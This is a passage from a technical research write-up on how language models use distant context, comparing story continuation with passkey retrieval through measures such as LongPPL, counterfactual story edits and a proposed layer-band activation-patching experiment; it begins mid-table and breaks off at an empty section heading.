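| Task | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | 22.0 | 20.4 | 22.0 | 26.0 | 23.5 |
| HotpotQA | 53.1 | 57.5 | 50.7 | 55.3 | 44.8 |
| Finding the passage that matches a summary | 72.5 | 76.5 | 83.5 | 83.0 | 76.0 |
| Code completion within one file | 63.9 | 59.6 | 63.6 | 64.3 | 63.2 |

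Performance on questions about stories was best with context stored at layer 11, just inside the middle third, while layer 3 was good enough for passkeys in the long-context version. Matching a summary to its passage, which depends on meaning, also improved with depth. These results fit the first half of the conjecture, that meaning becomes usable around the middle of the model. But the entire gain on stories came between layers 10 and 11, and performance on HotpotQA was best at layer 6. Code completion, which often depends on exact names, was slightly better at layer 11 than at layer 3. The researchers tried no late layer on any of these tasks.

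## How to measure whether a story continuation uses distant text

Most tests of these memory systems on stories used short-answer questions or average loss on whole books. Neither shows whether a model continuing a story uses a particular event from many pages earlier. Comparing story continuation fairly with passkey retrieval requires a measure that does.

### Why average loss hides the effect

Language models can often predict the next word in a book from the last few sentences. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled positions in documents of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens, including book chapters, and kept those where a model predicted the next token correctly and confidently. They then looked for the shortest stretch of recent text that still let the model do so. In 75 to 80 percent of cases, the last 96 tokens were enough. The sample excludes words that the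 model failed to predict, which may include some of the plot's surprises.

In *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that extending one model's context from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens lowered its average loss on six books only from 2.105 to 2.015. But many individual predictions changed. Depending on the model, doubling the context from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens made 40 to 45 percent of tokens easier to predict and 35 to 42 percent harder. Predictions of nouns and adjectives improved most.

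Some of that improvement may be unrelated to the book's contents. Hu and colleagues found that models became more confident with longer contexts, whether or not their top prediction was right. Greater confidence lowers the loss on words that a model already predicts well, even if it has learned nothing new about them.

### The gain for a single token

To see where distant text helps, a researcher can calculate the distant-context gain separately for each token t, counting the last w tokens as recent text:

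gain_t = log p(x_t | all earlier text) − log p(x_t | last w tokens)

Suppose the woman who gave away her house key in chapter three gave it to Tom, and in chapter twenty she arrives home in the rain. The next sentence is "She had no key, so she called Tom." The probabilities here are invented:

| Token | Probability, recent text only | Probability, whole text | Gain in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
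| had | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| no | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1.61 |
| key | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.39 |
| , | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| so | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| she | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| called | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Tom | 0.01 | 0.40 | 3.69 |
| . | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.11 |

The total gain is 6.84 nats, and "no", "key" and "Tom" account for 98 percent of it. If this sentence is on a page of 500 tokens and nothing else on the page depends on distant text, the average gain is 0.014 nats per token. That average would barely distinguish a model that uses the earlier text about who had the key from one that doesn't.

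How a researcher removes the distant text also matters. Vakilian and colleagues hid it from attention but left it in the input, so the remaining tokens kept their original position numbers. Deleting the text would also have changed those numbers.

### Perplexity on the tokens that need distant text

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?*, proposed LongPPL, which computes perplexity only on key tokens, much like the ones used in the freezing experiments. A separate evaluator model selects a token if it meets two conditions:

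- Its gain is more than 2 nats, so the distant text makes it at least 7.4 times as likely.
- Its log probability with the whole text is above −2, which means a probability of at least 13.5 percent. This removes tokens that remain hard to predict even with all the text.

If K is the set of selected tokens, the score of the model under test is:

LongPPL = exp(−(1/|K|) Σ_{t∈K} log p(x_t | all earlier text))

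The main test of LongPPL used government reports and a recent context of 4,096 tokens. Across nine models, lower LongPPL went with higher scores on LongBench, a long-context benchmark (correlation −0.96), while ordinary perplexity had almost no correlation with those scores.

The evaluator should be a different model from the one under test. When Fang and colleagues used the same model for both, LongPPL no longer distinguished good long-context models from bad ones, probably because a model with poor long-range access selects only the few tokens for which that access works.

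Key tokens can be sparse. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) repeated the procedure on 50 government reports of up to 32,768 tokens and found 3,920 key tokens, or about 80 per report, though one report had none. Qiao and colleagues, in their study of hybrid models, skipped texts with fewer than ten key tokens because the scores were unstable. A single chapter of a novel could easily have fewer than ten, so a story test needs many books.

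The later paper *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds a control called ShortPPL. It covers tokens that the evaluator predicts reasonably well but that distant text makes slightly harder to predict. If a change to a model raises both scores, the change has probably damaged the model's general use of language as well as its access to distant text.

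LongPPL can miss tokens that show whether a model uses earlier parts of a story. Of the ten tokens in the example, it would select only "Tom", which the model could predict by copying a name. It would reject "key" because the gain is too small, and "no" for the same reason and because its probability stays below 13.5 percent. Yet the prediction of "no" shows that the model has used the fact that the woman can't get in.

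The thresholds therefore favour exact strings, and Fang and colleagues validated them partly on retrieval tests. A researcher comparing stories with passkeys should also report the total gain and separate tokens that appear in the distant text from tokens that don't, because the story measure may otherwise be mostly another copying test.

Perplexity may be a flawed measure even on the right tokens. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) argues that it tends to favour less confident predictors, especially with long inputs. Vakilian and colleagues instead compare the model's whole next-token distribution with and without the distant text, using a distance that is zero when the two are identical. This measure doesn't depend on the author's next word, so it suits fiction, where many next words are acceptable. However, it shows only that the distant text changed the prediction,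 not that the change made sense.

### Gist and specific facts

Distant text can help a model predict a continuation even if the model doesn't follow the plot. From a few chapters, it can learn that a book is a Victorian romance with long sentences and a heroine named Margaret. This gist makes thousands of later words slightly more likely. A specific fact, such as Margaret giving her key to Tom, affects only a few words, and using it requires binding the key to Tom.

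Older models seem to have relied heavily on the gist of earlier text. In *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (2021), researchers took the earlier part of Wikipedia articles and either shuffled the words within sentences or deleted everything but the nouns. Either change removed less than 15 percent of the information the models could use. Shuffling makes "Margaret gave Tom the key" indistinguishable from "Tom gave Margaret the key", so most of the benefit didn't depend on who did what.

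*Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result for books. Its main model, the Routing Transformer, gained almost nothing on average from text more than 2,000 tokens back, and shuffling that text made little difference. Distant text did help the model predict words that had last appeared that far back, and the overall benefit was larger for novels than for textbooks or magazines. It did not help the model choose the real next 128 tokens from six candidates.

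Only the top two of that model's 22 layers could attend directly to distant text. The conjecture predicts roughly this result for such a design, with better prediction of repeated words but no better recognition of the next passage. However, the model had only 490 million parameters and might have failed to follow a plot no matter which layers had long-range attention.

Replacing the distant text in stages can separate these contributions. Let L be the average loss on the same page with four different versions of the earlier text:

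| Earlier text | What it can supply | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the last w tokens | Nothing distant | |
| Another book by the same author | Style and genre | L(none) − L(other book) |
| The real text with its words shuffled | Also names, objects and topics | L(other book) − L(shuffled) |
| The real text | Also who did what, and in what order | L(shuffled) − L(real) |

The three contributions add up to the total gain. The last may be overestimated, because shuffled text is unlike anything in training and could itself disrupt the model. Still, this comparison could help show whether TTT-E2E's advantage on books came from plot or from authors' habits.

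A summary would be a less clean replacement for the distant text. In *The Sleeping Agent* (2026), generic summaries kept only about 8 percent of named entities and 3 percent of time expressions word for word, but preserved much of the factual content.

### Changing an early chapter

Editing an early chapter tests more directly whether a model uses a specific fact from it. Sun and colleagues tested a model that was about to predict the heading "Chapter V", 2,300 tokens after the heading "Chapter IV". When they changed the earlier heading to "Chapter V", the loss on the "V" in the later heading rose by more than 10 nats. The model clearly used the distant text, but only to count chapters, so a large effect from an edit doesn't by itself show that a model follows the story.

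Research on story edits began with very short texts. *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation* (2019) changes the second sentence of a five-sentence story and has a model rewrite the ending with as few alterations as possible. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) includes a story in which Kimmy lands in Paris and enjoys the museums. In the edited version, her plane crashes and everyone on board dies, but one fine-tuned model returned the original ending unchanged, with Kimmy shopping and "very excited".

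In a novel, three kinds of edit make different demands:

- **Name.** Tom becomes Paul throughout the early chapters. The model can follow this edit by copying the new name.
- **Possession.** Tom and Paul both appear in every version, but a different one receives the key. The names are equally available, so the model must bind the key to the right person.
- **Fate.** A character dies or survives. The model has to infer what can no longer happen, and there may be no particular word to copy.

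The last w tokens before the test must be identical in both versions, so that any difference in the prediction has to come from the distant text. The researcher also has to correct every later sentence that reveals the original fact, or the model will have conflicting evidence.

Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025) found in *Finding Flawed Fictions* that those corrections can be extensive. Changing a character's nationality, for example, might also require a new name. The researchers used language models to create plot holes. They picked a fact from a story's first act, rewrote the story as if that fact were false, and joined the original first act to the rewritten later ones. They kept only facts of moderate importance, because changing trivial ones had no effect on the rest of the story and changing fundamental ones made it nonsensical. They also discarded rewrites with more than five changes.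 People still rejected about 30 percent of the results. A continuation test also needs the rewritten first act to keep the story consistent, but the same selection and checks would work.

Scoring should compare the two versions. Let A be the version in which Tom has the key and B the version in which Paul has it. After "so she called", the score is:

D = [log p(Tom | A) − log p(Paul | A)] − [log p(Tom | B) − log p(Paul | B)]

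Suppose the probabilities of Tom and Paul are 0.40 and 0.02 in version A, and 0.10 and 0.30 in version B. Then D = 3.00 − (−1.10) = 4.10 nats. A model whose probabilities don't change with the edit scores zero, even if it always gives Tom a higher probability because he is the more prominent character.

This score covers only places where the researcher knows which words should change. To find other places, *Unsupervised Editing for Counterfactual Stories* (2021) divides each word's probability under the original events by its probability under the edited events. Words with a high ratio are most likely to conflict with the edit.

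The model can also write freely, and a judge who doesn't know which version the model read then decides which version the continuation fits. This is closer to real storytelling but less sensitive. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Stories* that models often contradict facts they established in their own long stories, most commonly facts about details and time. When a continuation doesn't reflect the edit, the cause may therefore be careless writing rather than missing information.

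### When a task only looks semantic

A model can use a familiar pattern to solve a task that seems to require understanding. Štorek and colleagues (ACL 2026) measured how often this happens. They placed a short Python function among 20 to 80 unrelated ones, totaling about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, and varied its position. They tested lexical recall by asking models to reproduce the function, and semantic recall by asking what it would return for a given input. The semantic test used functions from the CRUXEval benchmark.

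Their counterfactual measure removes lines from the function and checks how much accuracy falls. If R(C) is accuracy on the complete function C and R(C′) is accuracy on an incomplete version, the sensitivity of the task is the average over all incomplete versions of:

(R(C) − R(C′)) / (R(C) + ε)

Here ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. When the researchers ran the incomplete functions in Python, removing a single line lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points. Language models were much less affected, because their predictions often relied on what such functions usually do. With half the lines gone, their accuracy fell by 59.74 percent for predicting outputs and 44.15 percent for predicting inputs.

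The researchers then designed SemTrace, which makes guessing almost useless. Each function takes a number x and returns a list of four to ten entries, each made by adding a different random number from −100 to 99 to x. For x = 81, a line that subtracts 43 should produce 38, and the other lines don't help to predict that result.

As the function moved towards the middle of the input, the median fall in accuracy was 2.39 percent for verbatim reproduction, 53.36 percent on CRUXEval and 92.73 percent on SemTrace. These falls are relative to each model's best accuracy at that length, so going from 80 to 40 percent counts as a 50 percent fall. Difficulty alone doesn't explain SemTrace's larger fall, because without the surrounding code, the six larger models had a higher median accuracy on SemTrace (86.19 percent) than on CRUXEval's output task (55.38 percent).

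GPT-4.1 was an exception, with near-perfect SemTrace scores at every position. When the researchers used four-digit numbers, its accuracy fell by up to 31 points at middle positions. They suggest it had memorized two-digit sums and only needed to look up the numbers. But larger sums also require more computation, so the result doesn't establish memorization.

The same problem is likely in fiction. A model may predict that a widow cries at a funeral without using the earlier text that says whose funeral it is. The line-removal test is easy to apply here too. If deleting the sentence in which Tom receives the key leaves the model just as likely to predict "Tom", the example doesn't test memory of that sentence.

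SemTrace also doesn't fit neatly into the conjecture's distinction between meaning and exactness, because the model needs the exact numbers in the code but usually doesn't copy them into its answer. A difference between story continuation and passkey retrieval could therefore come from exactness, copying, or the processing between reading the text and answering.

### Matched tasks in the same book

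An ordinary passkey test differs from a story test in all these respects and in its surrounding text. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which tests models on claims about novels, points out that a hidden sentence is easier to retrieve when it is unrelated to the text around it. The passkey should therefore be in the same book as the story test, at the same place and the same distance from the answer.

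*Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) comes close to this by inserting invented facts about fictional characters into Balzac's novels. Intermediate tasks can then vary one property at a time:

| Task | What the early chapter contains | What the model must do | Exact string? | Part of the story? | Question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain passkey | An unrelated sentence giving the number 48213 | Repeat the number | Yes | No | Yes |
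| Plain fact | An unrelated notice that a bridge has closed | Say whether a lorry can cross | No | No | Yes |
| Quotation | An odd remark Tom makes as he takes the key | Repeat the remark | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paraphrased answer | Margaret gives Tom her key | Explain in other words why she can't get in | No | Yes | Yes |
| Passkey in the plot | Margaret's aunt tells her that the safe opens with 48213 | Continue "She turned the dial to" | Yes | Yes | No |
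| Story continuation | Margaret gives Tom her key | Continue the scene at the locked door | No | Yes | No |

The passkey in the plot is probably the most informative addition. If its results match those for the plain passkey, exactness matters more than narrative. If they match those for the story continuation, the usual contrast between the tasks may come from the question or the unrelated text. Comparing the quotation with the paraphrased answer tests exactness, since both tasks use the same story and include a question.

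The score D works for every task, because each early passage can have two versions with different answers. In the passkey task, the answers are two different numbers. When an answer has several tokens, the researcher adds up their log probabilities. They score both answers with each version of the passage, so differences in the answers' length or general likelihood cancel out.

Oskin's models rarely found distant items when the cue shared no word with them, so the cues need to match too. The passkey question and the story scene should either both repeat a word from the source or both avoid doing so.

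Finally, the fact must not reappear between the source and the test. Searching for names will miss a later remark such as "her friend still had it", so a researcher should also delete the source sentence and check that the model can no longer give the right answer. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) measures the shortest context that recovers 90 percent of a token's full-context performance, which can help here. If that length is much shorter than the intended distance, the model is using nearer text.

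### Books the model already knows

Famous novels are poor test material because models may have memorized them. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), researchers got a model to reproduce the first *Harry Potter* book almost word for word. One line that the model seemed to have invented came from an earlier edition.

Memorization can distort the distant-context gain in either direction. If the last page is enough for the model to identify the book, the model can reproduce the next sentence from its training data without the earlier chapters, and the gain will be too small. If the model needs the earlier chapters to identify the book, the gain will be large even though the next sentence still comes from the training data.

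One common remedy is to change the characters' names, as *∞Bench* (2024) does to create "fake novels". *XL²Bench* (2024) also changes places and times and translates novels between English and Chinese. These changes make recitation harder, but a well-known plot may still be recognizable. A model may also insert names from other books. *Speak, Memory* (2023) found that when ChatGPT and GPT-4 filled in a missing name wrongly, they were more likely to name a character from a book they had memorized than from one they had not.

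Editing a fact gives better protection against answers recalled from memory, because a model that has memorized the text will favour the original fact. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) goes further by replacing the original fact in both copies of a document, with a different invented value in each, so neither answer matches anything the model has memorized. The score D also removes any preference for one answer that is equally strong in both copies.

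New or unpublished stories are safer still, though they also need checking. *ANIMASK* (2026) tested every story on six models in five ways:

- identifying the work from its first 300 words
- filling in a missing character name
- continuing a 60-word passage exactly
- predicting the ending from the title and a summary of the setup
- recognizing the story from its title, author and place of publication

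The researchers reviewed every apparent match by hand. Some matches came from easily guessed names, and the researchers did not count a conventional ending as evidence of memorization. A story can pass all five tests and still be predictable, so the check with the source sentence deleted is still needed.

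## An experiment that could separate the explanations

To test the conjecture directly, a researcher would need to cut chosen layers off from distant text on both kinds of task in the same model. No one seems to have done this. In the closest published comparison, Song and colleagues removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B one at a time and scored two tasks by the probabilities the model gave to candidate answers. On key-value lookup, removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 80 points, while removing any later layer made almost no difference. HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a short passage, showed the same pattern, with losses of up to 30 points when an early layer was removed.

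Song and colleagues conclude that retrieval depends mainly on shallow layers. It seems more likely that the model can't process any text properly without its first layers, and that the remaining layers can compensate for the loss of any one of them. In the older LLaMA-1 7B, removing layer 8 or 10 also hurt lookup, so the pattern varies within the Llama family. Removing a layer disables everything it does, so a better experiment would remove one piece of distant information and leave the layer otherwise intact.

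### The protocol

This experiment uses the matched tasks from the previous section, which put a passkey and a plot event at the same place in the same book.

1. **Fix the bands.** Before looking at any results, divide each model's layers into early, middle and late thirds. In a 32-layer model, these are layers 1 to 10, 11 to 21 and 22 to 32.
2. **Write two versions of each book.** Version A gives the key to Tom and version B gives it to Paul, or the two versions contain different passkeys. They have the same number of tokens and differ only in the source passage.
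3. **Save both caches.** Run the model on each version and save the KV cache for everything except the last 4,096 tokens, which are the same in both.
4. **Swap one band.** Run the last 4,096 tokens of version A again, but let the layers in one band read version B's saved entries. Record how far the prediction moves from A's answer towards B's.
5. **Cross bands with tasks.** Do this for every combination of band and task, using the same books.
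6. **Change the size of the cut.** Swap single layers, then everything above each layer.
7. **Change the position.** Repeat the swaps at the reading position.
8. **Repeat the whole experiment** in several model families, at two sizes each, with 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens of text.

The first step prevents the common mistake of choosing the bands after seeing where each task's effect peaked, which could make the tasks look different by chance alone. David and Fomin (2026) avoided this in *Context Is King* by testing the same nine relative depths, from 10 to 95 percent, in every model they patched.

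### Swapping in a matched document

Swapping in version B's entries at every layer is equivalent to running the model on version B, because the last 4,096 tokens are identical. An ordinary run therefore gives the largest possible effect. Swapping only some layers creates a mixture that never occurs in normal use, but the mixture is mild because the two caches differ only where the changed passage has affected them. Keys and values should be swapped together, because Johnston and Smith found that mismatched pairs can themselves cause damage.

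Noise is much less safe than matched replacements. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared the two in GPT-2 models. Corrupting the subject of a sentence with noise to locate factual recall produced a clear peak in the feed-forward layers around layer 16. The peak almost disappeared when the subject was replaced with a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. Across the settings tested, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with matched replacements.

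They also found a likely reason. Some heads in GPT-2 small copy the name that should come next, and on normal prompts these heads gave that name 58 percent of their attention. Exchanging the names in the prompt moved that attention to the other name. Adding noise split the attention, with 26 percent on one name and 21 percent on the other, so the noise disrupted the copying mechanism as well as removing the information. In a comparison of layers, that disruption could produce a peak unrelated to where the model reads distant text.

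A good pair of prompts differs in exactly one respect. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, gave models a false statement, such as that the capital of France is London, and told them either to believe it or to ignore it. One set of pairs changed only this instruction, another changed the question, and a third changed the city in the false statement. This let them search separately for the layers that process the instruction and those that retrieve the answer. The book experiment also needs separate sets of pairs. Changing the passkey shows where the model retrieves it, and changing only which of two passkeys is requested shows where the model processes the request.

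### Source and reading positions

Swapping cache entries for the distant text shows which layers' entries the model uses while it processes the last page. The researcher can swap the entries for the source passage alone or for all the distant text. If swapping all of them has a much larger effect, the entries for tokens after the source passage must also contain the fact.

For the reading side, the book experiment could adapt a method from Minder and colleagues. They patched only what attention added to the last token's state, because that is where information from the context should arrive. The book experiment should extend this patching to every token from the question's key word onward, since Oskin found that some retrieval happens before the last token.

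Suppose that swapping the late layers' cache entries for the distant text doesn't change the answer, but swapping those layers' attention outputs does. The late layers would then be getting the fact from nearby tokens that had already picked it up, not from the distant text itself. That would support a role for late layers in producing exact strings, but engineers could still delete the distant text from those layers' caches. If neither swap has an effect, the entries may still contain the fact in a form that only a trained probe could recover.

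### Single layers, bands and everything above a layer

Swapping a single layer shows whether the model can do without the fact in that layer. Swapping a band of layers tests them together, since they may be able to replace one another. Swapping every layer above layer k shows how much the model still has to read at that depth. Plotting this effect for every k gives a curve that falls to zero where the reading is complete.

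Single-layer effects don't reliably add up to the effect of a band. When Zhang and Nanda patched windows of 3, 5 and 10 feed-forward layers, the peak effects were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sums of the single-layer effects. Redundancy can also hide an effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, cite a case in which later components made up for about 70 percent of what a disabled component had contributed. With that much compensation, disabling a layer that normally adds 10 units to the right answer's score would lower the score by only 3.

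They also recommend patching in both directions. Putting B's entries into a run on A tests whether the model needs a layer's information, and putting A's entries into a run on B tests whether that information is enough. Doing both helps find redundant layers and layers that must work together.

### The normalized effect and the interaction

The two tasks need a common scale. Let S be the score on a task. The normalized effect of a cut is:

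E = (S_intact − S_cut) / (S_intact − S_all)

Here S_cut is the score after cutting the chosen layers, and S_all is the score after cutting every layer. If cutting every layer hides the distant text completely, the denominator is the distant-context gain for a story and the accuracy that depends on distant text for a passkey. E is the share of that gain or accuracy that cutting the chosen layers removes.

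The layer-by-task interaction is:

I = (E_late − E_middle for the passkey) − (E_late − E_middle for the story)

The conjecture predicts a positive value. Suppose an experiment gave these invented results:

| Layers cut | Share of story effect lost | Share of passkey effect lost |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | 60% | 50% |
| Late | 20% | 45% |
| Late minus middle | −40 points | −5 points |

The interaction is −5 − (−40) = 35 points, so late layers matter more for the passkey, relative to middle layers, than they do for the story, which is part of what the conjecture predicts. But cutting the middle layers does more damage on both tasks, so there is no crossover, in which the passkey would depend most on late layers and the story on middle ones. The conjecture would be only partly right, because late layers would contribute to exact retrieval but middle layers would still matter more.

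A crossover within each task is much stronger evidence than the interaction alone, because comparisons between tasks depend on how each task is scored. The table does contain a crossover between tasks, since the middle cut hurts the story more than the passkey (60 against 50) and the late cut hurts the passkey more than the story (45 against 20). But normalizing fixes only the ends of each scale, at 0 and 100 percent, and doesn't guarantee that 50 percent means the same thing on both. A different scoring rule for the passkey might turn 50 and 45 into 70 and 65, and both cuts would then hurt the passkey more than the story. No rule that keeps the order of the scores could make the late cut hurt the passkey more than the middle cut does.

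*Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) shows how comparisons between abilities can go wrong. The study disabled parts of small language models one at a time and looked for parts that mattered more for recognizing the right word than for producing it, or the reverse. Disabling a few parts did enormous damage, more than a hundred times the median in GPT-2. Three successive indices of selective damage mostly measured total damage, with correlations between −0.88 and −0.97. Converting the damage to ranks removed this problem but left too little room for any single part to stand out.

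In the same study, both scores also contained the log probability of the correct word. Changes in that quantity explained 96 percent of the variance in production damage and 57 percent in recognition damage. The two abilities seemed to fail together mostly because the scores shared this term. In the book experiment, the story and the passkey should therefore have separate prompts and answers.

### Why exact match is misleading

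A passkey answer counts as correct only if the model ranks every correct digit first. Suppose the right number leads the next most likely number by 8 nats of log probability, and that the middle cut reduces this lead by 5 nats and the late cut by 2. The right number stays ahead after either cut, so accuracy doesn't change and neither band seems to matter. If the lead had started at 4 nats, the same middle cut would have reduced accuracy to zero, while the late cut would still have seemed harmless. Accuracy therefore depends on how easy the passkey was as well as on what the layers do.

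Heimersheim and Nanda warn about both errors. A measure with a threshold can make an important component look useless, or give all the credit to the one that happens to push the answer over the line. They generally prefer the difference in log probability between two answers. For a swap between versions, the score is:

m = log p(A's answer) − log p(B's answer)

The normalized effect is then (m_A − m_swap) / (m_A − m_B). Its denominator is the score D from the previous section, so stories and passkeys both use log probabilities. The researcher can also report exact match as a secondary result.

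This measure also has a weakness, because general damage to the model can produce a large effect. In the earlier example of Tom and Paul, m was 3.00 in version A and −1.10 in version B. If a cut damages the model so badly that both names become equally unlikely, m falls to 0 and the normalized effect is 3.00 / 4.10, or 73 percent. The researcher should therefore check each log probability separately. A genuine swap makes Paul more likely, while general damage usually makes both names less likely.

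### Controls for damage and difficulty

A short-context version of each task is a better check. It moves the key sentence to a few hundred tokens before the answer, within the text that the swap leaves alone. The distant parts of the two versions still differ, but only in a detail that doesn't affect the answer, such as the colour of a carriage. The model no longer needs the distant text, so any fall in the score after the same swap is general damage. A band where the score falls a lot can't count as evidence for either task.

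*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) looked for the parts of 20 models that handle reasoning about other people's thoughts. As a control, it compared disabling those parts with disabling the least active ones. A similar control here would swap an equally large stretch of distant text that doesn't contain the source passage. This swap should have no effect in any band.

The tasks should also be equally difficult. If the intact model always retrieves the passkey but often misses the plot event, a cut can appear to affect the two tasks differently just because the model started with a larger margin on one of them. The researcher can make the passkey task harder by adding similar labelled numbers until D is about equal on both tasks. *Task Schema and Binding* (Kim, 2025), a study of learning from examples, excluded combinations of model and task on which the model was already at least 95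 percent accurate, because patching had no room to improve it.

A normalized effect can become very large when its denominator is small. In Kim's results on a task that matches letters with numbers, effects reached 300 percent or more of the normal one in several models, and 520 percent in one. Kim interprets values above 100 percent as patches that strengthen the normal effect, but values this large probably also mean that the normal effect was small. The book experiment should average the numerator and the denominator separately over all the books before dividing, so that a few books with almost no distant-context gain can't dominate the result.

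### What counts as a double dissociation

Psychologists call a full crossover a double dissociation, a term that is easy to use too loosely. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) defines it for networks as a case where disabling one part impairs function A and spares function B, while disabling another part impairs B and spares A.

Kim reports a double dissociation between recognizing the type of task and binding particular pairs. In one test, Kim copied the output of a late feed-forward network from a run whose examples matched people with foods into a run whose examples matched people with sports. The model's predictions shifted towards foods in every trial. In the other test, Kim copied the whole hidden state at layer 22 of a 24-layer model from a prompt in which Tim plays basketball into one in which Tim plays tennis. The model answered "basketball" 62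 percent of the time.

These two success rates come from two different patches, which isn't enough to show a double dissociation. Kim would also have to show that the first patch doesn't affect the pairs and that the second doesn't affect the type of task. The second patch probably does affect the type of task, because the hidden state at layer 22 already includes the output of the late feed-forward networks below it. The tests also used different thresholds, since the first required only a shift in probability towards foods and the second required one exact word. The book experiment avoids these problems by applying the same cuts to both tasks and scoring them in the same way.

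David and Fomin come closer to a proper crossover. They gave models a new order for the days of the week and asked which day came after Monday, for example. They then replaced the hidden state of "Monday" with that of another day. In all 84 trials, Gemma-31B answered with the day that followed the inserted day in the new order. When the prompt gave the normal order, the same patch produced the day that followed the inserted day in the normal order, again in all 84 trials. Answers from the other order were no more common than chance (14 percent).

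The book experiment should include two of their controls. Inserting the day's state one token away from the right place worked only in the earliest layers, so the effect depended on position. Inserting a random vector of the same length changed the answer no more often than chance, so the size of the disturbance didn't cause the effect. Their experiment is a good model for the design, but it isn't evidence for the conjecture, because it found a dissociation between two contexts rather than between two groups of layers. The same layers near the middle of the model worked in both contexts.

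The result also depended on model size. In the smallest Gemma model, the patch worked 90 percent of the time with the new order and never with the normal one. In the smallest Qwen model, it worked 73 percent of the time with the new order and always with the normal one. Only the models with 12 billion parameters or more gave the clean result in both conditions. Running the book experiment only on a small model could therefore show a difference between tasks that disappears in larger models.

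### How many models, and how many books

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested how well patching results carry over to new models, using up to 36 models from 14 families on 11 simple tasks, such as giving the past tense of a verb. Their patches were vectors that summarize a task from a set of examples, so that the model can do the task without seeing any. With one kind, called function vectors, only 20 percent of the combinations of model and task reached 90 percent of the model's normal performance with examples. An extensive search for better settings raised this to only 52 percent. The best layer for inserting the vectors varied widely across models and tasks, and some models didn't respond at any layer.

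These results concern inserting a task, not retrieving information from a long document, but they make it hard to trust a layer map from one or two models. The analysis therefore has to treat the model, as well as the book, as a source of uncertainty. Suppose six models gave interactions of 35, 28, 41, −12, 5 and 30 points. The average is 21 points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from just below 0 to 43. More books would make each of the six numbers more precise but wouldn't narrow this interval much. Only more models would do that, preferably from different families, since models in one family often share training data and design.

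Within each model, the researcher should resample whole books, because tokens from the same book are not independent. Each book contains both tasks, so the interaction can be calculated for each book and then averaged. The final analysis could follow the regression in *On Emergent Social World Models*, which includes the type and size of the model and the interaction between what the researchers disabled and the type of task. The book experiment would add terms that let this interaction differ between books and between models.

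The result should also hold for new tasks of the same kind. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) identified the 0.1 percent of neurons that mattered most for one task, then disrupted them while the model did another. If a model has separate systems for separate kinds of reasoning, the damage should be greater when both tasks are of the same kind. Similarly, if late layers matter for retrieving plain passkeys, the same intervention should also make the model worse at repeating a character's odd remark.

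### A check that doesn't use patching

The effect of patching a layer can depend on other layers, so patching one layer at a time may not isolate that layer's role. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) inserted a model's states for an instruction, such as "state whether or not it can fly", into a prompt that lacked it. Inserting the states of two layers together often helped more than the two separate effects combined. They tested this on the ten best pairs for each task, which favours pairs that work well together, but the result agrees with what Zhang and Nanda found for windows of layers.

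They therefore developed a method that changes nothing in the model. For a single input, they hold fixed the attention weights, the scaling between layers, and the pattern of active and inactive units in each feed-forward network. The model then reduces to a sum of linear paths, each leading from one input token through a series of layers to the prediction. The method calculates how much each path adds to the score of the right answer. In the 1-billion-parameter models they traced, three different instructions used nearly the same attention heads in the first few layers and different heads in the later layers.

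In the book experiment, this method could show the layers where paths from the passkey's digits cross to later tokens. If these matched the layers identified by the swaps, patching's assumptions would be unlikely to explain the result. But the method is not ready for long documents. There are too many paths to trace them all, so Bigoulaeva and colleagues follow each head only to the token it attends to most. In a long text, that token is often the opening marker, so the analysis could miss a head that also reads the passkey. The check would have to use short versions of the tasks or follow several tokens per head.

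### What each account predicts

The invented figures below show the pattern that each account predicts for the share of the effect lost.

| Account | Story: middle / late | Passkey: middle / late | Interaction | Further result that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle binds, late extracts | 60 / 20 | 20 / 60 | +80 | The passkey in the plot behaves like the plain passkey |
| Gather first, consolidate later | 60 / 5 | 60 / 5 | 0 | Cutting everything above two thirds does little damage on either task |
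| Process the request, then retrieve | 30 / 50 | 60 / 20 | −60 | Adding a question to the story moves its figures towards the passkey's |
| A few heads | Any | Any | Any | Swapping only the retrieval heads in a band does nearly all the damage |
| No stable pattern | Varies | Varies | Changes sign | Models differ by more than the variation between books can explain |

In the second row, an interaction of zero supports the gather-first account only if the experiment was precise enough to detect a difference. An interval from −40 to 40 points would be too wide, because it would include the 35-point interaction from the worked example. The fourth row is compatible with any of the others, because the heads could be in different layers for each task.

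### What it would cost at 128,000 tokens

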